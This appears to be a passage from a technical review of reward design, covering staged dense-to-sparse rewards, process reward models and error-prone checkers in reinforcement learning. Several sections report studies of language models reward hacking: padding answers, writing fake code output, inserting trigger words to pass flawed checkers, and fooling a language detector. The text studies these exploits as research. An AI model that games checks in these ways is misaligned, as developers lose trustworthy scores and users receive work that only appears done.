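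Learning the proxy's weights doesn't guarantee that training will end on the sparse reward alone, because nothing forces the weights to zero. Adjusting them also requires feedback from the true reward. In pole balancing, the agent gets plenty of feedback when the pole falls, but an agent that never completes its task would have no evidence for adjusting the weights. The method can therefore correct a bad proxy, but it still needs some early successes.

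### Value estimates from the old reward

Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts returns, alongside the policy. They make actions more likely when they lead to higher returns than the critic predicted. After a switch to the sparse reward, the critic still predicts returns under the dense proxy.

In the corridor, walking to cell 9 and staying there has a proxy return of −3.6, so a well-trained critic predicts −3.6 from cell 0. After the switch to the sparse reward, the same behaviour earns 0, which is 3.6 more than predicted, and a success earns 1, which is 4.6 more. At first, the algorithm therefore strengthens the early moves of failed and successful attempts almost equally. A proxy with positive rewards causes the reverse problem. If the critic predicts a return of 45 and a success now earns 1, the algorithm weakens the moves that led to success.

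Wu and colleagues compare three ways of making the switch in RHyVE:

- A hard switch changes the reward and keeps both the policy and the critic, which has to correct itself.
- Potential-based smoothing adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the new reward, where Φ is the old critic's estimate at the time of the switch. The agent still gets feedback at each step, and in theory the best policy is the one for the new reward. But the old estimates may be poor, and if the current critic also starts from them, they count twice at first.
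- A critic reset keeps the policy and starts the critic from scratch. This removes the outdated estimates, but an untrained critic gives unreliable guidance for a while.

In the main experiment on the cabinet task, agents started on a dense reward and moved to one that was more faithful to the task. Each figure is an average of eight runs:

| Training | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
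| Final reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Hard switch at epoch 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Hard switch at epoch 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Switch at epoch 50 with smoothing | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The hard switch at epoch 50 had the highest peak and final scores, but the difference in peak score could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Its individual runs peaked anywhere from 0.03 to 0.66. The methods differ more clearly in final score. An agent that trained on the final reward from the start, with extra training to match the amount RHyVE's tests use, peaked at 0.339 but finished at 0.019. Extra training could therefore explain much of the gain in peak score, but not the better final score.

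Training on the early dense reward throughout gave a peak of only 0.013 in five runs. The paper gives the same figure for training only on the late reward, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.215 in the table.

A second experiment varied both the timing and the method of the switch. These are the final success scores, again averaged over eight runs:

| Epoch of the switch | Hard switch | Smoothing | Critic reset |
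|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.127 | 0.147 |

The hard switch scores highest when the switch is made at epoch 50 and lowest at the two later switch times, when a critic reset does best. This would make sense if a critic becomes harder to correct the longer it has trained on the old reward, but the scores are too noisy to establish that. Both experiments include a hard switch at epoch 50 with what seems to be the same set-up, yet its peak score was 0.389 in the first and 0.185 in the second.

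Resetting also had a drawback, because the critic's outputs reached much larger extremes afterward than with either of the other methods. When Freitag and colleagues reset their robots' networks at the switch, in two runs on each of two tasks, training became unstable at first but then recovered to a similar level.

Algorithms that reuse stored experience may also learn from out-of-date rewards. Freitag and colleagues avoid this by storing each part of the reward separately and recalculating the total with the current weights. An agent can then keep learning from its first-stage attempts using the current reward.

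RHyVE also tested rewards written by language models. A hard switch at epoch 50 raised the average peak score from 0.145 to 0.207 on one set of these rewards and from 0.211 to 0.639 on a second. But in development runs on the first set, agents did better with no switch. On a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, as did training on the final reward alone. That reward was already dense, so an easier first stage could add little.

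### Does fading the proxy improve the final policy?

In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a gradual handover from dense to sparse reward on robot tasks made up of several subtasks. A model trained on demonstrations estimates which subtask the robot has reached and how far it has got. The shaping reward is the change in this estimate, and its weight falls linearly during part of training. The researchers argue that dense feedback is most useful when successes are rare, but can later dilute the success signal and favour local gains.

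AtomicRL's formula gives another reason to fade the shaping reward. The shaping reward is a difference in potential, but on the last step AtomicRL sets the reward to zero instead of the potential, so failed attempts keep their credit for progress.

Suppose success is worth 1, the shaping weight is also 1, and rewards are not discounted. A policy that finishes half the time and otherwise makes no progress earns about 0.5 × 2 = 1. A policy that finishes 40% of the time and otherwise gets three-quarters of the way earns about 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.25, so training favours the less successful policy. The more successful policy earns more only when the weight is below about 0.29.

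AtomicRL also changes how credit spreads through an attempt. Ordinarily, if a robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, the failure counts against the earlier actions too. The paper's method, SAPO, weakens the signal from a failed subtask before it reaches the subtasks that came earlier. The researchers compared it with PPO on LIBERO-LONG, a set of ten long simulated tasks, starting from a policy that they deliberately trained on fewer demonstrations:

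| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse success reward | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Reward for each subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Progress shaping at constant weight | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Progress shaping with fading weight | not reported | 89.6% |

Each success rate is based on 500 trials, 50 on each task. The gain from fading, from 89.0% to 89.6%, is only three successes. The margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points, so these trials can't show whether fading helped. PPO's gain of 18 successes from dense shaping could also be due to chance. The gain from SAPO with the sparse reward is much larger, at 48 successes, so better credit assignment mattered more here than any choice of reward. The table has no result for PPO with fading, so we can't tell whether fading helps an ordinary learner more.

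*From Connectivity to Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer sign that withdrawing the dense proxy late in training matters. Each agent has two levels, one that proposes subgoals and one that tries to reach them. As the agent explores, it builds a graph of the states it has visited and trains a network to predict how easily one state leads to another. Both levels receive extra reward based on these predictions.

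Because this proxy is learned from the agent's own experience, it is least reliable at the beginning. The schedule therefore starts without it:

| Episodes | Weight on the dense reward |
|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000–4,000 | rises to 1 |
| 4,000–15,000 | 1 |
| 15,000–17,000 | falls to 0 |
| 17,000–20,000 | 0 |

In a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, giving the dense reward full weight from the start slowed learning. Agents that kept a high weight on it late in training ended up worse than those that phased it out. This supports withdrawing an imperfect proxy, but the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers show learning curves without final figures. They acknowledge that the dense reward changes which policy is best, and that its effects on exploration and stored experience may last after the schedule ends.

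*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) also delays the dense reward, but for a different reason. Its agents first explore under the sparse reward, then receive potential-based shaping for getting closer to the goal. In theory, this shaping never has to be removed.

### Other things to hand over

Not every two-stage curriculum ends on a sparser reward. The one that Freitag and colleagues tested moves to a fuller reward. The robot first learns only from the task terms, including any shaping. Training then adds terms for behaviour, such as smooth or energy-efficient movement:

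reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms,

where w rises from 0 to its target. On four ManiSkill tasks, average success was 97.6% with the curriculum and 62.1% when agents trained on the full reward from the start. For a simulated mobile robot, success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. Both results used three random seeds. The behaviour terms could reward an agent for hardly moving, so adding them later gave it a chance to learn the task first.

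These results are evidence about when to switch rewards, but not about whether dropping a dense proxy helps, because the task terms stayed to the end. Of three fixed switch times, only the earliest, at 250,000 steps, did noticeably worse than the others, and even that beat training on the full reward throughout. Sudden and gradual changes worked about equally well, with a slight advantage for slower ones. The researchers had expected the method to tolerate sudden changes because the first reward is part of the second. Sudden changes may work less well when the switch removes the first reward.

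Another option is to transfer an agent's knowledge of the environment without its policy. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) first train a "teacher" to drive in a simulator with a dense reward based on exact measurements such as lane position. The teacher learns both a policy and a world model, which predicts how the situation will change. A "student" then learns a new policy from scratch on the sparse task reward, while its world model is trained to match the teacher's. The student doesn't copy the teacher's actions or value estimates, both of which depend on the dense reward.

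On unfamiliar lane-following routes, the students succeeded about 23% more often than the teachers. On unfamiliar overtaking routes they succeeded up to 27 times as often, so the teacher in that case must have succeeded in less than 4% of attempts. The students also beat agents that trained on the sparse reward without a teacher. The dense reward had therefore helped the students learn how the environment works, even though the policy it produced did not transfer well to new routes.

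## Rewarding steps or only answers in language models

To train a language model to solve problems, developers can use an outcome reward or a process reward. An outcome reward scores the finished answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution, and is usually sparse. A process reward scores each intermediate step and is the closest equivalent to a robot's per-step progress reward. The step scores usually come from another neural network, called a process reward model. Like the miscalibrated camera in the corridor, this network can be consistently wrong, and the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

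### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A process reward model takes a problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and outputs a score for the newest step. Developers typically build one from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number. They then train it on solutions with labelled steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training loss for a solution of n steps as

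−Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 if the label marks step i as good and 0 if it marks it as bad, and rᵢ is the predicted score, between 0 and 1. Confident mistakes cost the most. Scoring a bad step at 0.99 adds 4.6 to the loss, while scoring it at 0.5 adds only 0.7.

The best-known step labels come from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had annotators judge every step of a large set of mathematical solutions, and these labels became the dataset PRM800K. Because human labeling is expensive, other researchers estimate the labels by having a model continue the solution several times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the right answer. With eight continuations, the estimate for a step with a true success rate of 50% is typically off by about 18 percentage points. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey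 by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which such estimates were often worse than human labels.

A person judges whether a step is correct, while the continuations measure whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. The two labels can differ because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. Developers also have to decide what counts as a step. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe methods that score every token, merge neighbouring steps, or divide the text where the model is less confident.

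Process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and tested it on 1,024 answers per question from a model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6%. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it trains the language model to produce whatever the process reward model scores highly.

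### Why adding up step scores rewards extra steps

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, and language-model training usually leaves them undiscounted. The return from step t is then the sum of the scores from step t to the end, including all their errors. Since the model decides how many steps to write, this sum can be misleading even if every score is accurate. Here are three invented responses to one problem:

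| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 4 steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Correct with padding | 4 steps at 0.9, 6 at 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Long and wrong | 9 steps at 0.8, 1 at 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The long wrong response earns twice as much reward as the short correct one. Averaging the scores would remove the benefit of padding, but one fatal mistake in a long solution would barely lower the average. Using the minimum score ranks the correct response above the wrong one.

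PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, therefore replaces the sum with the minimum. The return from step t is the lowest score from that step onwards, and steps after the worst one get a return of zero. In practice, the researchers reweight the scores and then add them up as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T).

Lower scores get more weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum becomes the minimum score.

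Cheng, Qiao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step training response that ended in a wrong answer. Its scores could be negative, and the first three steps only planned the solution.

| Step | Score | Return when summed | Return in PURE, T = 1 | Return with exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
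| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0 |

With summing, training makes the three planning steps more likely and every later step less likely, including the two later steps that scored well. The model therefore learns to plan without solving the problem. The researchers observed this, and training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. With PURE, every step becomes less likely, as it would with an outcome reward for a wrong answer, and the first mistake gets the lowest return. The exact minimum would give the first seven steps the same return, so the softer version assigns credit better here.

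Taking the minimum of the scores instead of their sum also limits how errors accumulate. If no score is off by more than ε, the sum of n scores can be off by as much as nε, but their minimum can be off by at most ε. The bound on the lost return therefore falls from 2nε to 2ε.

The drawback of taking the minimum is that a single false alarm can ruin a correct solution's score. If the process reward model wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, it will fail at least one step in 64% of correct 50-step solutions. Leaving out a step also never lowers the minimum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found reward hacking of several kinds, including responses with a single step or none. To prevent the single-step kind, they adjusted the baseline they subtract from the returns.

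### Correct steps and useful steps

Another way to avoid rewarding padding is to reward progress. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with a 30% chance of solving it:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for correctness | Reward for progress |
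|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Find a useful substitution | 80% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Make an arithmetic slip | 20% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Notice and repair the slip | 80% | 1 | +0.6 |
| State the correct answer | 100% | 1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | 4 | 0.7 |

A solution with only the substitution and the answer would earn 2 for correctness but the same 0.7 for progress. The intermediate probabilities cancel, as intermediate potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving the final outcome minus the starting probability. The model therefore earns no extra progress reward by restating the problem or by making mistakes and then fixing them.

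Progress rewards have a different weakness. Unlike correctness rewards, they encourage a logically wrong step if it raises the chance of a correct final answer, for example when two errors cancel out.

The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate "prover" model to finish it. If the prover always succeeded or always failed, no step would register as progress, so the prover's success has to depend on the steps taken. They report that reinforcement learning with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome reward models, and over 6% more accurate.

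### DeepSeek's objections and later results

In the 2025 paper on their reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to counter this takes more computation and complicates training. They still found process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding searches, but thought the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

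PURE, published a few months later, partly addresses the third reason. In tests on three base models, step scores with PURE's modified minimum matched the performance of exact answer checks in about 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained on step scores supplemented with 10% exact answer checks. It solved 82.5% of the problems in AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

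These results fit the pattern in robotics, where a dense proxy speeds up learning and adding a little of the true reward then improves the outcome. But counting training steps leaves out the work of labelling PRM800K and the compute needed to run a second network on every response. Later evidence for step rewards comes from the World Potential Model, described earlier, which consistently outperformed outcome-only training.

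Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process rewards are often better than outcome rewards for choosing between answers, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

#### A study where every process reward failed

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) had little success with process rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, such as "6 of these cost 18 dollars less than 9 of those". In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half of the puzzles have no valid derivation, and the correct answer to those is "Unknown" for a price or "No" for a conclusion.

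The researchers tried many process rewards. They divided the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps using another language model, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried several ways of combining step scores with the outcome reward. No version gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either kind of puzzle. They also found that any plausible reward had to be specific to the task.

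They give no scores for these attempts, so how close any of them came is unknown. The failure also isn't evidence that outcome rewards are better, because an outcome reward alone did badly on the price puzzles too:

| Training | Prices: 0.6B | Prices: 1.7B | Prices: 3B | Logic: 0.6B | Logic: 1.7B | Logic: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
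| Outcome reward, easier puzzles first | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Outcome reward, correct solution in every group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 78.3% |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

With the outcome reward alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. This is hard to escape with GRPO, because a group of identical answers provides no gradient.

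In the last row, the researchers addressed this problem directly by adding a correct worked solution to each group of five attempts, as if the model had written it. If all five attempts fail, the correct solution has an advantage of about 2.2 and each failure about −0.4, so the model can still learn. Starting with easier puzzles also gave most of the models some early successes. Both methods supplied correct answers to learn from without scoring any steps.

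### Partial credit when successes are rare

Partial credit for a whole answer can also get a model past this stage, and doesn't require the developer to define or judge steps. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this on a deliberately simple task, which was to produce one exact film quotation of 68 characters. The sparse reward required the full quotation, with a small deduction for extra text. The dense reward was

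max(0, 1 − D/n),

where D is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the response into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

| Model | Exact quotation before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
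| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward helped most when the model succeeded occasionally but too rarely for the sparse reward to work well. Qwen2-7B didn't need the dense reward. Qwen3-8B never learned the quotation with either reward, so a dense reward doesn't guarantee that a model will discover a behaviour it doesn't already produce.

The edit-distance reward also gives little incentive to fix the last wrong character. The target quotation has no apostrophes, so a response that adds the missing apostrophe to one word fails the test but still earns 0.986. The edit-distance reward helped the weaker starting model, but it did worse than the sparse reward on a version of Qwen3-1.7B that the researchers had prepared, which already produced the quotation 14% of the time. With the sparse reward, that version reached 98.7%.

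The second experiment used a single problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Another language model checked each finished response for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer, 117, earned 1, and a known near miss, 118, earned 0.6. The researchers made later milestones worth more to encourage the model to continue. They also deducted 0.3 from responses that kept repeating steps without reaching the answer, because models can otherwise collect partial credit by repeating early steps.

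Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time. The sparse reward raised this to 10.2% and the dense reward to 92.2%, measured over 128 attempts. However, the researchers wrote the milestones for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. The result shows how much accurate partial credit can help with exploration, but it is little evidence of how well a process reward model would work when it has to judge unfamiliar problems.

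In another run, they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer. The dense reward then raised its average score to about 0.6, but the model never solved the problem. A response earns 0.6 for the near miss, or for reaching all five milestones with a wrong answer, so the model may have settled one step short of success, like the agent that stays in cell 9 of the corridor.

#### Putting a document back in order

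*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* compares the two rewards on a less artificial task. The researchers removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and shuffled them, and the model had to put them back in order. A random guess is right half the time with two paragraphs but once in 40,320 attempts with eight. The dense reward is the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, provided the model uses each one exactly once. Even a random order puts one paragraph in the right place on average, so partial credit is available from the start.

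Training with the dense reward raised average scores on RULER, a benchmark of other tasks with long documents, from 58.8 to 67.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 68.9 to 72.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The sparse reward did about as well on the LLaMA model but much worse on the Qwen model, perhaps because rare rewards made training unstable.

The Qwen model was also sensitive to the training data. When the researchers used fewer documents and always removed the same number of paragraphs, it scored between 64.7 and 65.8, lower than before training, even with the dense reward. RULER measures how well the training carries over to other tasks, so the scores don't show which reward made the model better at ordering paragraphs.

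### Four rewards for planning a trip

The travel-planning study by Wu and colleagues is the most complete comparison of sparse, dense and staged rewards for language models. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 artificial travel requests and tested them on the 1,000 test tasks of the TravelPlanner benchmark. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check for common sense, such as whether the route is reasonable, and for the user's requirements, such as whether it stays within budget.

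They compared four rewards:

- The dense sum adds the fractions of checks passed to bonuses for passing a whole category.
- The semi-sparse reward gives 1 for each category passed in full and another 1 for overall success.
- The sparse reward gives 1 for overall success and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward uses the dense sum for two rounds of training, the semi-sparse reward for two and the sparse reward for one.

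All four rewards arrive only at the end of an attempt, so the comparison is about partial credit and doesn't test step-by-step feedback.

| Reward | Success: 1.5B | Success: 3B | Success: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense sum | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

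Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from staged rewards, larger ones do better with a simple dense reward, and a sparse reward alone is not enough. The results support these conclusions only weakly. With 1,000 test tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates is about four percentage points. The sparse reward trails the best reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points for the three model sizes, all within that margin. The 5.8-point gap between the dense sum and the staged reward at 7B is larger, but the table gives only one result for each combination and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

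Learning from the sparse reward was easier here than in the film-quotation task because imitation training had already solved most of the exploration problem. The researchers had first trained each model to imitate 1,198 successful plans, which raised success rates from almost zero to between 6.9% and 19.7%. If all tasks were equally hard, 44% of the smallest model's groups of eight attempts would contain a success at the start of reinforcement learning, compared with 83% of the largest model's.

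The dense sum also includes the task's own criteria. A plan gets the maximum score only if it passes every check, which is what success requires. A model that could always produce a perfect plan would do so under any of the four rewards, so the dense reward put no limit on final performance that staging could remove. Staging might have had a larger advantage if the dense reward had been based on faulty estimates of plan quality.

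Other training choices mattered more than the reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model reached 49.9% success when it trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when all the requests were hard. With the semi-sparse reward, switching the training algorithm from GRPO to ARPO, which explores more when the model is uncertain, raised the 1.5B model's success from 30.1% to 37.5%, more than it reached with any of the four rewards under GRPO. With the dense sum, however, the 7B model did worse under ARPO than under GRPO.

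Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on travel plans affected other abilities. The models answered questions from seven benchmarks using a search tool for Wikipedia:

| Reward | Average score: 1.5B | Average score: 3B | Average score: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense sum | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
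| Sparse | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The 7B model trained on the dense sum did best at planning trips but fell 5.2 points below its starting score on these questions. The researchers attribute this to overly dense rewards, which they think made the model specialise too much in the travel task. Its score fell on all seven benchmarks, but almost half of the drop in the average comes from Bamboogle, where it answered 20 fewer of only 125 questions correctly.

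Density also can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model lost 3.2 points with the sparse reward, the least dense of the four. The dense sum more than doubled the 1.5B model's starting score and beat both the sparse and the staged reward. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's average only with the semi-sparse reward, and by just one point.

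## Whether the sparse reward is itself free of error

Switching from the dense proxy to the sparse reward removes the proxy's limit on final performance only if the sparse reward is correct. Whether the agent has finished the task is usually determined by a test suite, an answer checker or a model that classifies camera images. These are proxies too, and an agent can learn to satisfy them without doing the task.

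### How completion signals go wrong

A checker can give a false pass, which rewards a failure, or a false fail, which withholds the reward for a success. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors in the training of language models. The usual direction of the error depends on what the checker examines:

| Checker | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare answers | False fails | 10.4% false fails and no false passes on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems |
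| Language model as judge | False passes | 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails on the same problems |
| Unit tests for code | False passes | An automated attacker got a known-wrong fix past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark |

A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Some language-model judges have approved a response containing only a colon. Similar errors occur when a vision model decides whether a robot has succeeded, as in Robo-Dopamine.

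Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not capture the problem the designer intended. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls program verifiers "an unusually honest source of reward", yet its training method adds an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier.

The designer may also care about more than the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that looks only at answers gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. If the aim is sound reasoning, the guess is a false pass even when its answer is right.

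### Errors that treat every policy alike

Suppose a checker passes a fraction f of failures and fails a fraction m of successes, whatever the policy. As with the noisy checker in the section on per-step errors, a policy that succeeds with probability p then has a pass rate of

f + (1 − f − m)p.

The ranking of policies stays the same if f + m is below 1. At f + m = 1, every policy has the same pass rate. Above 1, the ranking reverses, and training favours policies that fail more often.

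Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how much such errors slow down GRPO. With large groups, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

(1 − f − m) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the pass rate. For a model that is right half the time, this gap is 2 with a perfect checker and about 1.4 with f = 0.2 and m = 0.1.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They flipped the test results at random and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

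| False passes (f) | False fails (m) | f + m | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved clearly when f + m was below 1, barely changed at 1, and lost almost all of its ability at 1.1.

False passes did more harm than the same rate of false fails, which may be because they shrink the advantage gap more. By the formula, at a success rate of 12.8%, the gap is about 1.6 with 70% false fails but only 0.7 with 70% false passes. Passes are rare but always correct when the only errors are false fails, so they stand out more than a correct answer does when most wrong answers also pass. The experiment used groups of eight, which make this difference smaller but don't reverse it.

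In theory, random errors with f + m below 1 only delay learning, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. The experiment was too short to confirm this. The prediction fails if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it began. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, trained with such a penalty and a fixed budget, and random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

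#### Whether errors fall on whole groups

The same error rate can do different amounts of harm depending on which attempts the errors affect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. In one version, they chose each group of attempts with probability n and inverted every test result in the chosen groups. This reverses the sign of every advantage in those groups, so the average advantage is 1 − 2n times its usual size. At n = 0.2, it is 60% of its usual size and still has the correct sign.

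Late in training, the average score was within one point of the noise-free 0.890 at every tested noise rate up to 20%. It was two points below the noise-free score at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. At 20%, the margin of error ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Noise did more harm when it affected attempts separately, because it then changed their order within the group. The best score was 0.900 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, it fell to 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when single attempts flipped and 0.854 when single test results flipped. The two lowest scores are averages of only two runs.

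Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result came from a single run, and the two judges may have differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as in how many.

### False passes that a policy can seek out

The formula assumes that f is the same for every policy. In practice, some ways of failing may pass far more often than others.

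Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time and passes only when it succeeds, while a trick never succeeds but passes 90% of the time. A policy that uses the trick in a share x of its attempts has

- a pass rate of 0.9x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.3x
- a success rate of 0.6(1 − x).

Using the trick more often always raises the pass rate and lowers the success rate, so the policy with the highest pass rate uses the trick every time and never succeeds. Honest work would pass more often than the trick only if it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the same checker can be harmless on easy tasks but very harmful on hard ones.

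A test of the checker before training could easily miss this. If the model initially uses the trick in one attempt in 1,000, the trick causes false passes in only 0.09% of attempts. But with the kind of penalty described for the drawer-opening robot, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the trick relative to honest work by e^(0.3/β), so the trick becomes more common than honest work when β is below about 0.043.

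Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested false passes of this kind on decimal addition. They gave the checker a deliberate flaw, such as passing any response that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy after training was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

The words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Those trained with "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of responses containing the trigger. A common trigger tended to cause a collapse if this average was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to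 die out.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

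False fails were much less harmful, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at the sums.

Occasional access to a correct checker also helped. Using one at every tenth step was enough to prevent a plateau, though learning was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they combined it with correct reasoning.

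#### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Real false passes aren't always easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. The model was rewarded for passing either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, scored with the larger test sets, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang estimates that the difference is probably at most 0.75. About half of the false passes were programs that really were wrong. The rest were counted as false passes because of the extra tests or other quirks of the suites.

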